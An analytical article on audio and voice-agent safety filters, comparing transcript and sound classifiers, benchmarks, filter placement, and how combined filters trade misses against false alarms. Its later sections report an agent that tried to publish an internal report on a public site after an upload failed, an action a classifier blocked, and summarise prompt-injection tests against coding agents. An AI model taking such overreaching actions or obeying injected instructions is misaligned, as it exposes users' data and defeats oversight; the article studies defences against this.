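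*ToxicTone* compares all three designs on 5,207 Mandarin clips, about a third of them toxic. Its classifiers differ only in the encoders that supply their input. The two error rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier's input | Toxic clips missed | Harmless clips flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript (SONAR) | 41% | 22% | 0.575 |
| Sound (SONAR) | 50% | 17% | 0.540 |
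| Sound (XLS-R) | 37% | 20% | 0.609 |
| Transcript and emotion | 30% | 26% | 0.625 |
| Transcript, sound (XLS-R) and emotion | 37% | 16% | 0.642 |

SONAR has matching encoders for text and speech, so the first two rows are the fairest comparison of a transcript with the sound. The transcript had a slightly higher F1 score, but the sound scored higher with a different encoder, XLS-R. This suggests that the choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice between transcript and sound. Combining all three inputs gave the best score. It reduced both misses and false alarms compared with the transcript alone, so the extra inputs did more than shift the threshold.

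The benefit depended on what made a clip toxic. Every combination of inputs had an F1 score between about 0.73 and 0.75 on clips that were toxic because of specific words. The three inputs together did best on angry and sarcastic tones. The transcript did best on threatening tones, but few clips had that label, so this result is less certain.

The comparison by Bell and colleagues shows how a classifier can have fewer false alarms and still be worse overall. They tested both the text-only version of MuTox and the full version, which receives the recording and its transcript. They tuned the thresholds on separate data to give all the classifiers about the same precision. When a clip mentioned a social group, the false positive rate rose for the text-only version but fell for the full version, which made no false alarms on clips that mention Muslims. Both versions wrongly flagged more clips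 that mention Black people than clips that mention no group, and still more that mention White people, but adding the sound made these increases smaller.

On the test clips, however, the full version had higher precision than the text-only version but the lowest F1 score of the four classifiers, so its recall must have been lower than the text-only version's. Some of its advantage on false alarms may come from flagging fewer clips, and comparing the two versions at equal recall would show how much. The text-only Detoxify also had a low false positive rate, so sound was not essential for achieving one.

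Neither Detoxify nor the full version of MuTox flagged any of the 48 clips on which the annotators could not decide or agree. Bell and colleagues count this as a false positive rate of zero, but the sample is small, and it is debatable whether flagging one of these clips would be a mistake. In one, the speaker says "you fuckers", and the annotators could not tell whether it was a joke.

### Harm that only the sound reveals

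In *Beyond Content*, 6,728 of the 32,561 English clips count as toxic only because of their delivery. The paper's own classifier, ToxiAlert, which works directly on the sound, put 92% of the sarcastic clips in this group in the right category, and 98% of both the frightening and the sexual ones. ToxiAlert had an F1 score of 0.83 for recognising toxic delivery, compared with 0.003 for GPT-4o Audio and 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, two audio language models. Access to the sound therefore does not guarantee that a model will detect toxic delivery.

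ToxiAlert had an advantage because it was trained on clips from the same dataset. More than a third of that dataset is synthetic speech, for which the researchers chose voice characters likely to sound toxic, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the synthesiser. On recordings from Ghosh and colleagues' dataset, a version of ToxiAlert caught 81% of toxic utterances but flagged about 36% of harmless ones, while GPT-4o Audio caught 49% and flagged about 10%. Many platforms would have no reason to block a clip just for sounding sarcastic or frightening.

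*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* examines whether sound changes what voice agents do. Its benchmark, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, such as healthcare, banking and emergency services. Within a scenario, the caller's words stay the same, but the correct action almost always depends on the sound. In one, a customer agrees to have a utility disconnected on Friday. The agent should put the disconnection on hold if a medical monitor is beeping in the background, and schedule it otherwise. An agent that ignores the sound will get one of the two versions of the call wrong.

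The benchmark checks the agent's action against a fixed answer, so it needs no human or AI judge. Two of its measures correspond roughly to a filter's misses and false alarms. Unsafe execution is the share of calls needing protection in which the agent carries out the routine request anyway. Over-triggering is the share of ordinary calls in which it takes a protective action. The study tested 28 systems in September 2026. Of these, 23 could also handle the same calls from an exact transcript. The table compares them with a pipeline in which a text model received Whisper's transcripts.

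| | Unsafe execution | Over-triggering |
|---|---|---|
| 23 systems, exact transcript | 54% | 13% |
| The same 23 systems, audio | 42% | 13% |
| Whisper and a text model | 58% | 15% |

The systems were using information from the audio that the transcript lacked. Over-triggering stayed at 13%, but it would have risen too if the audio had only made the systems more cautious.

The average hides large differences between systems. To find out which ones made real use of the sound, the study calculated:

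> gain from sound = (score with audio − score with exact transcript) − (the same difference for Whisper and the text model)

The score is the share of correct actions on calls with a special sound or manner of speaking, with partial credit for acceptable alternatives. The subtraction removes changes that come from transcription alone, such as a drug name hidden by noise. Only 11 of the 23 systems had a gain clearly above zero, including just one of the seven commercial agents for live conversation that could take the test.

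The best systems usually had more trouble deciding what to do about a sound than recognising it. All four leading systems identified the medical monitor when asked, yet three scheduled the disconnection. The study estimates that perfect recognition would raise their average score by only 0.04, compared with 0.28 for perfect decisions. The sound helped systems almost only in scenarios that included instructions for responding to it. A moderation model may similarly need a written rule for a frightened whisper or a child's voice, as well as access to the recording.

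A filter can also judge a transcript with a description of the sound added. Given an exact transcript and a sentence describing the caller's delivery or the background sounds, a text model scored 0.76. The best system that received the audio without this help scored 0.57. But the sentence came from the instructions used to create the recording, so it was more reliable than any automatic description. With automatic tags for emotions and sounds, the pipeline scored 0.39, compared with 0.34 for the plain one. The approach therefore needs a component that describes sounds well.

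VoxParity tests agents rather than filters, mostly with synthetic speech in a single voice. It also contains only situations where the sound matters, so a filter on ordinary voice messages would probably gain much less than 12 points.

### Joining the two paths

Kang and colleagues' AudioGuard uses the two-path design. One path, SoundGuard, scores the recording for individual sounds and voices, including gunfire, screams, a child's voice and the voices of more than 6,000 public figures. The other, ContentGuard, transcribes the speech with Whisper. TextGuard, a classifier based on Google's Gemma 3, then scores the transcript for 15 categories of harm, such as fraud and misinformation.

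Each rule lists one or more of these scores and a threshold for each. A rule applies only if every listed score reaches its threshold, and the system then allows the recording, blocks it or sends it for review. For example, a rule could block misinformation in a politician's voice while allowing either the misinformation or the voice on its own. Developers can change the rules without retraining either classifier. But a rule that requires both a voice and a topic won't apply if either path misses its part.

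Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with audio language models on their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, and on four others. For clips with speech, an answer counted as correct only if it identified both the sound or voice and whether the words were safe.

| Accuracy | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
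| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs tests | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Average of the four other benchmarks | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.3% |
| Average of all seven tests | 87.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |

AudioGuard beat Gemini 3 by an average of about 25 percentage points on its developers' benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, but by only 4 on the others. On AudioSafetyBench speech, almost all of the gap came from identifying voices. The test asked models to name the celebrity speaking, which AudioGuard's SoundGuard component was built to do and a general-purpose model may do badly or decline to do. When judging the words, AudioGuard's TextGuard component was right 93.6% of the time and Gemini 3 93.4%. A platform that doesn't need to recognise celebrities should therefore expect a much smaller benefit.

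The selection of clips also biases AudioSafetyBench against transcript-only filters. Kang and colleagues kept unsafe clips only if existing transcript-only filters had not flagged them. Those filters would therefore miss every unsafe clip in the benchmark, however well they worked on ordinary recordings. TextGuard's high accuracy on transcripts of the same speech suggests that many of the clips did contain the evidence in their words, and that the earlier filters were too weak or followed different rules. Kang and colleagues do not report how many more harmful clips the full system caught than ContentGuard alone, or how many extra false alarms SoundGuard caused. A platform would need both figures to decide whether the second path was worth adding.

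Some of the published accuracies also conflict. On the ElevenLabs tests, AudioGuard was right about both sound and words in 89.0% of cases, but SoundGuard was right about the sound in only 79.0%. The combined accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy for either part.

AudioGuard took 1.42 seconds per recording, compared with 3.25 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.54 for GPT-Audio. AudioGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it ran on a local graphics card, while the other two ran over the internet. Two smaller audio language models were faster than AudioGuard but much less accurate. AudioGuard's two paths run in parallel, so adding SoundGuard to an existing transcript filter should cause little extra delay.

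For platforms that keep filtering transcripts, the most useful result is that TextGuard became more accurate when its training texts contained typical recognition errors. Kang and colleagues added these errors by turning the texts into synthetic speech and transcribing them again. This raised average accuracy on the words from 91.7% to 94.8%, which removed more than a third of the mistakes. The method requires no new labels and no sound classifier. Real speech produces more varied errors than synthetic speech, so the improvement could be smaller on a platform's own recordings.

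The advantage of mature text classifiers also depends on the language. After training only on English, TextGuard had an F1 score of 0.86 in English but between 0.56 and 0.69 in the 16 other languages tested. It still did better than the untrained version of Gemma in all of them.

### One encoder for both tasks

VoiceShield, the guardrail by Ranjan and colleagues, uses Whisper's encoder to produce both a verdict and a transcript. The encoder converts the recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). Whisper's decoder turns these vectors into a transcript, while a small classifier averages them and computes the probability that the speech is malicious. On a mid-range graphics card, the verdict takes 90 to 120 milliseconds, and the complete process, including the transcript, takes 280 to 350 milliseconds. A voice agent can therefore block a request before the transcript is ready.

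Ranjan and colleagues say that this design prevents error propagation, which is true only in the sense that a wrong word in the transcript cannot affect a classifier that never receives it. Noise or an unfamiliar accent can still distort the vectors used to produce both the transcript and the verdict. The test did not measure whether this design makes fewer mistakes than a chained filter, since Ranjan and colleagues did not run one on the same clips. They also did not report a word error rate or vary the noise level.

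VoiceShield's errors suggest that the problem remains. Of the seven malicious clips it missed, four had background noise that masked the speech. The one harmless clip it flagged had a non-native accent and two people talking at once. Speech recognisers also do badly in these conditions.

Another possible weakness is that averaging could hide a single harmful word, much as long documents dilute a harmful question for a text guardrail. The encoder produces 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of sound, so a half-second slur accounts for about 25 of them, or less than 2% of the average. Ranjan and colleagues see the reduced influence of brief sounds as an advantage, but their test hardly examined this risk because their clips averaged only eight seconds and the malicious ones were typically whole requests.

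### When the training labels come from transcripts

A classifier that works on sound can still learn a transcript filter's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained one on more than 11,800 hours of real voice chat in five languages, far more than people could easily label. Instead, a recogniser transcribed the recordings and a text classifier labelled the transcripts, which saved money and spared annotators from hearing a lot of abuse. But if the recogniser missed a slur, the clip could be labelled harmless, and if it transcribed a slur that nobody said, a harmless clip could be labelled toxic. Toxicity conveyed only by tone would go unlabelled.

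In the first section's invented example, the transcript filter flagged 865 harmful clips and about 1,282 harmless ones. If a developer used those verdicts as labels to train a sound classifier, about 60% of the clips labelled harmful would be harmless, and 135 harmful clips would be labelled harmless. The classifier can partly average out random mistakes, but it will tend to learn consistent ones. If a recogniser often turns an ordinary word into a slur when people with a certain accent say it, the classifier may learn to flag that pronunciation.

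Real data suggest that mislabelling on this scale is possible. For *ToxicTone*, researchers ran a text classifier on transcripts of 770,000 clips and kept those that scored above 0.75, along with 600 clips found with a word list. Human annotators judged 32% of the resulting 52,000 clips toxic. If the researchers had used the classifier's labels, about two-thirds of their toxic examples would have been harmless by the annotators' standard.

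Liu and colleagues had people label their test recordings, so the test could reveal mistakes that the classifier had learned. They reported average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A classifier that guesses at random has an average precision about equal to the share of recordings in the category. The first row of the table gives an estimate of this share based on hours of audio. The last row shows an improved version of the classifier. During training, it learned to match its representation of the sound to a text model's representation of the transcript, but in use it receives only the sound.

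| English voice chat, average precision | Profanity | Racism | Bullying | Dating and sexting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 64% | about 11% | about 15% | about 12% |
| Sound classifier | 93.8% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| Sound classifier with text-based training | 95.4% | 77.3% | 40.8% | 37.9% |

The classifier did best on profanity and racism, which often involve recognisable words, and much worse on bullying and sexual approaches. Liu and colleagues conclude that detecting toxic speech depends mainly on understanding its meaning, and the gains from text-based training support this. But the training labels came from transcripts, so the classifier had little opportunity to learn anything besides meaning. They also did not test the transcript filter that made the labels, so it is unclear whether the new classifier corrected some of the filter's mistakes or merely copied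 it using fewer resources.

Human labels do not remove the problem if a text classifier chose the clips. The *ToxicTone* annotators listened to the recordings, but they could not label a menacing remark whose polite transcript had kept it out of the dataset. Ghosh and colleagues also used a text classifier to choose which speech collections to annotate. Both datasets probably contain too few clips where only the tone is toxic, so results based on them may underestimate what sound adds. AudioSafetyBench has the opposite bias, because its developers removed the unsafe clips that transcript filters had caught.

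To compare the filters fairly, a platform can draw recordings at random from its own traffic, including many that its present filter passed, and have people label them by listening. Bell and colleagues advise annotators to rely mainly on the audio, because a recogniser may have filled gaps with words that nobody said. If harmful recordings are rare, the platform can add clips that either the transcript filter or the sound classifier flagged, as long as it adjusts the error rates to account for the added clips.

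## Where should filters sit in the chain, and how should their verdicts be combined?

A filter's position determines what it can check and how long the user has to wait. A voice agent offers four main positions.

| Position | What the filter can catch | Errors it inherits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming recording, image or question | Harm in the original, including tone and background sounds | None from upstream components | Little or none if it runs alongside the recogniser |
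| After transcription or retrieval | Harmful words, and harm inside retrieved documents | Misheard words, lost tone, dilution by documents | The check, plus transcription if the agent doesn't otherwise need it |
| The agent's reply | Harmful answers, whatever caused them | The agent's misunderstanding of the request | At least the time to check the first part of the reply |
| Before an action | Dangerous actions, even if nobody said anything harmful | Misheard details that still make an ordinary-looking action | The check, but only when the agent acts |

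LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* documents a filter in the second position, which checks each turn of a voice conversation after Whisper has transcribed it and before the language model responds. A chained agent needs the transcript anyway, so only the check takes extra time. But many newer agents work directly with sound. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes a single model that handles incoming and outgoing audio together, partly to avoid the delays of a chain. Holding back such a model's reply until a transcript arrives brings back some of that delay.

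### Speech that plays before the check

Voice agents often start speaking before they have finished composing a reply. The agent in *X-Talk* (2025) can split a long reply into short clauses, turn each into speech separately and play them in order. A filter that waited for the complete reply would prevent this early start, so many filters run while the agent is talking and interrupt it if they detect unsafe content.

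How much the user hears before the verdict depends on the guardrail's speed. In an invented example, an agent speaks 2.5 words a second and starts playing its reply 0.3 seconds after it begins to write. After half a second, it has written the first 100 characters, about 17 words. If the guardrail takes 0.4 seconds to check them, the user has heard one or two words when the verdict arrives. With a slower reasoning guardrail that takes three seconds, the user would hear about eight. OpenAI's voice software lets the app delete the rest of the reply before it plays.

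*SentGuard* (2026) avoids the problem by holding the reply in a buffer and releasing each sentence only after a check. The model keeps writing during the checks, so the user notices a delay only before the first sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a guardrail to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished reply are. In tests on text, this guardrail intervened in time more often and missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable one that looks for the point where the harm begins. Prediction could cause false alarms, for example when a reply repeats a dangerous request before refusing it.

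A filter on the agent's speech also has to cover everything the agent says aloud. *Ottilie* (2026) describes a virtual host that sells products live on Twitch. One filter drops unsafe chat messages before they reach the language model. Another checks all speech before broadcast, including prepared fallback lines, chat messages the host reads out, and viewers' names. A filter that checked only the model's replies would miss an insult in a username. About ten seconds pass between a viewer's message and the spoken answer, so viewers would hardly notice a check of a few hundred milliseconds, though it would be noticeable in an ordinary conversation.

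### Checks before an action

An agent can take a harmful action even when no one has said anything harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. A classifier that checks each action before Claude Code carries it out blocked the attempt. A filter that checked only the user's request would have missed it, because the request contained nothing harmful.

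This kind of filter needs information about the agent's surroundings, because the same command can be routine in one setting and dangerous in another. Anthropic's classifier gets details such as whether code is being sent to a public or private destination. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more of this context, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

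A check before an action is also affected by mistakes made earlier in the chain. If a voice agent mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" in an address, the delivery order looks normal. Only comparing the order with the recording or asking the user would reveal the error.

### The arithmetic of two filters

If two filters each have 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, 4% of harmful clips get past both (0.2 × 0.2). A system that flags a clip when either filter fires therefore has 96% recall. Its false positive rate is about 4%, because a harmless clip passes only if both filters pass it (1 − 0.98² = 0.0396). If the system requires both to fire, recall is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and the false positive rate is 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02).

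Now suppose that both filters read the same transcript, which has lost the evidence in 10% of harmful clips, and that neither catches any of those. To reach 80% recall overall, each filter must catch 80 of the 90 intact clips in every hundred, or 88.9%. If their remaining errors are independent, both miss an intact clip only 1.2% of the time, and flagging when either fires gives:

> recall = 0.9 × (1 − 0.111²) = 0.889

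| Rule | Recall, independent errors | Recall, shared transcript | False positive rate, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 80% | 80% | 2% |
| Flag when either fires | 96% | 89% | about 4% |
| Flag only when both fire | 64% | 71% | 0.04% |

Adding a third filter that reads the same transcript would raise recall only from 89% to just under 90%, and no number of such filters could exceed 90%. A filter that works on the audio does not have this limit. If its misses were unrelated to the first filter's, it would need a recall of only about 45% to add as much as the second transcript filter, whose recall is 80%. A second filter therefore helps most when it uses a different input from the first, even if it is weaker. Kang and colleagues' combination of an audio path and a transcript path follows this principle.

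Filters that share an input can also share false alarms. When two filters react to the same harmful word that the recogniser invented, their agreement provides little more evidence than one filter alone. If such words caused half of each filter's false positives, and both filters reacted to the same ones, requiring both to fire would leave a false positive rate of about 1% instead of 0.04%.

Filters with different designs can still fail on the same items, because some items are hard for both. Anthropic compared its Claude Code classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands and the testers blocked 143. The classifier had allowed only six of the commands that the testers blocked, so using both would have raised recall from 89.0% to just 89.6%. If their errors had been independent,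 recall would have been 90.5%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

### Both rules in practice

The classifier in Claude Code requires two filters to agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who must approve every command eventually stop paying close attention, and a filter with many false alarms would bring back those interruptions. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of an early two-stage version.

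| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also let through 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the data leaks. The share of overeager actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, but that is a difference of only five or six actions out of 52 real examples, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

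OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the opposite rule in an image generator. OpenAI turned testers' attempts to produce forbidden images into an automated test, which it ran first with its filters alone and then with the chat model also able to refuse. In the second run, a request was blocked if either the filters flagged it or the chat model refused it. According to OpenAI's figures, the share of cases that produced a forbidden image fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, while the share with an unnecessary refusal rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

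Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Requiring both filters to agree suits a system that interrupts someone hundreds of times a day, while flagging when either filter fires suits harms so serious that a platform will accept many false alarms to prevent a single case. A system can also use both rules, for example by sending a clip to a moderator when one filter fires and blocking it automatically when both do.

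### What developers publish about layered filters

OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* describes safeguards in both the model and the system around it. Later products have more layers. The *Sora 2 System Card*, for OpenAI's video generator, lists classifiers for users' prompts, frames of the finished video, transcripts of its audio, and comments.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. The system checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. If it detects a problem, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. These measures limit the harm from speech the user has already begun to hear. OpenAI gives no error rates for the checks. Its published evaluations cover the models' answers, and its red-teamers (people who try to provoke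 failures) worked without the system's safeguards.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, includes results for a complete system. A language model first decides whether to refuse the request. A second model, which can interpret images and text, checks all inputs to the image generator and then the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table shows some results for the Sunburst version, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

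| Prompts | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, shown to the user | Share of unsafe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The 1.09% is a share of all prompts, including the 77% for which the generator produced a safe image and the filters had nothing to catch, so it understates the filters' false negative rate. Among the remaining cases, they missed about 5% overall and more than a fifth in the wrongdoing category. Even these miss rates may be too low, because the blocked cases probably include requests that the first model refused before any image existed, and some of those might have produced harmless images. The card does not give the filters' false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary requests they block.

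### Separate checks for questions and documents

A system that checks the question, each document and the answer separately can avoid the flipped verdicts that She and colleagues measured, while still looking for harm inside the documents. A company can check the documents in its own library as it adds them, so users don't have to wait for those checks, but it has to check web pages when it fetches them.

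Claude Code has such a check for one kind of harm, hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent. The check scans web pages, files and other outside content. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the model's context before the model receives the content. The classifier that reviews actions then provides a second check later in the chain.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both checks with 720 attempted attacks on each model. With both in place, no attacks succeeded against three Claude models, but without them only 0.09% did, or about two in all, which is too few to tell much about how the checks contributed. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a comparable review of the agent's actions reduced successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%.

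If a system checks one question and five documents, and each check has a 2% false positive rate with independent errors, it wrongly flags something in 11% of harmless requests (1 − 0.98⁶). But the consequences can be mild, because the system can drop a flagged document and answer from the other four.

Separate checks on the question and the documents also miss harm that arises only when the model combines them, as in some of the unsafe answers that An and colleagues collected. Catching that harm requires checking the answer, which the guardrail can usually judge using only the question, without the documents.

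### Passing on the recogniser's doubts

A chained filter usually receives one transcript that doesn't show which words the recogniser had low confidence in. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, propose that each component should pass on a confidence score and a validity score with its output. Validity measures how well the present conditions match those in which the component is reliable. A recogniser that is unreliable when people talk over one another would report low validity in a noisy bar, even if its confidence was high.

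If several recognisers transcribe the same word, the system can weigh their answers:

> support for a word = (sum of confidence × validity for the recognisers that chose it) / (the same sum for all recognisers)

In an invented example, two speech recognisers transcribe a word as "gum", with weights of 0.24 and 0.28, and a third transcribes it as "gun", with a weight of 0.81. A majority vote picks "gum", although "gun" has 61% of the total weight. If a safety filter scored the sentence 0.1 with "gum" and flagged at a threshold of 0.5, it would pass the majority's transcript. The filter could instead score both versions and average the scores by weight. If the "gun" version scored 0.9, the weighted average would be 0.59, and the filter would flag the sentence.

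Latif and colleagues tested this weighting only in a simulation, and not for safety filters. With frequent overlapping speech, it recovered the right content 88.9% of the time, compared with 83.5% when the system used confidence alone. When the validity estimates ignored overlap, accuracy was 85.6%. The method also depends on accurate confidence scores, and Ramesh and colleagues found that many of the taboo words that Amazon's recogniser produced in error had high scores.

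They mainly argue that the agent must be confident of three things before it acts: what the words were, that the speaker was addressing it, and that the speaker had the authority to give the command. If it is 95% sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 86%.

Whether 86% is enough depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the action is right, G the benefit of a right action, C the cost of a wrong one, and κ the cost of bothering the user with a question. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. Asking is worth G − κ, if the answer always settles the matter. Acting is therefore better when:

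> p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, an agent should be at least 85% sure before taking an action if failure would mean a loss of 1, and 97% sure if the loss would be 10. An agent that is 86% sure may read out the weather, but it should ask before placing an order. A moderation filter usually cannot question the speaker, but for a similar reason it can send a doubtful clip to a human moderator.

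Latif and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from smart glasses, with agents that had to ignore remarks addressed to other people. The table shows how often an agent based on Qwen2-Audio acted on such remarks.

| What decided whether the agent acted | Acted on remarks to others |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 41.2% |
| A threshold on transcript confidence | 36.5% |
| A separate decision step, judging from the transcript who was addressed | 21.6% |
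| The same decision step, judging from the sound | 7.9% |

Transcript confidence helped little because the recogniser had often transcribed the words correctly. The fall from 21.6% to 7.9% came from the audio, since people use much the same words when talking to a friend as to a device.

The decision step reduced the share of genuine requests the agent fulfilled from 88.4% to 84.6%, assuming that users' answers always resolved its questions. If answers resolved only four-fifths of the questions, the share fell to 79.0%. The agent asked a question in about a third of all recordings, sometimes interrupting people who had not been talking to it. The researchers used three fairly small open models, and stronger commercial ones might need less help.

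The decision step took less than 0.1 milliseconds, and a separate detector took 9 milliseconds to determine whether the speaker was addressing the agent. Using the audio language model for this instead took 142 milliseconds. The agent can keep talking during the check, because only its actions have to wait.

### A separate path for urgent commands

Some commands should not have to pass through the chain at all. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, built a voice-controlled robotic arm for a wheelchair, whose user may be unable to push the arm away. An ordinary request goes to a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which receives the sound directly and proposes an action in a fixed format. Before the arm moves, a program with fixed rules checks that:

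- the format is valid
- the object and destination are clear
- the arm has training for the task, and the task is authorised
- the object is visible, the controller is ready and nobody has interrupted
- the movement stays within limits on speed and reach

A small detector on the device listens all the time for the words "stop" and "pause" and sends them straight to the arm's controller, so stopping doesn't depend on the language model or a network connection. Steinberg and Gal recommended a similar separation for their simulated robot.

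The arm halted on all 20 stop commands in the test, typically 210 milliseconds after the word ended. The language model correctly handled 55 of 60 other utterances, including ambiguous requests and remarks to other people. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries.

The test is too small to show that the stop command is reliable. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The first author spoke the 60 utterances, and lab members ran the trials at a fixed tray. No wheelchair users have taken part yet, and some may speak less clearly than the testers. Xiao and Cossovich did not report how often the arm stopped when nobody had asked it to, for example because of a television. The stop command also needs a working microphone and an audible word, so noise that drowns out an ordinary command could drown out "stop" too. A physical button within the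 user's reach would not have this problem.
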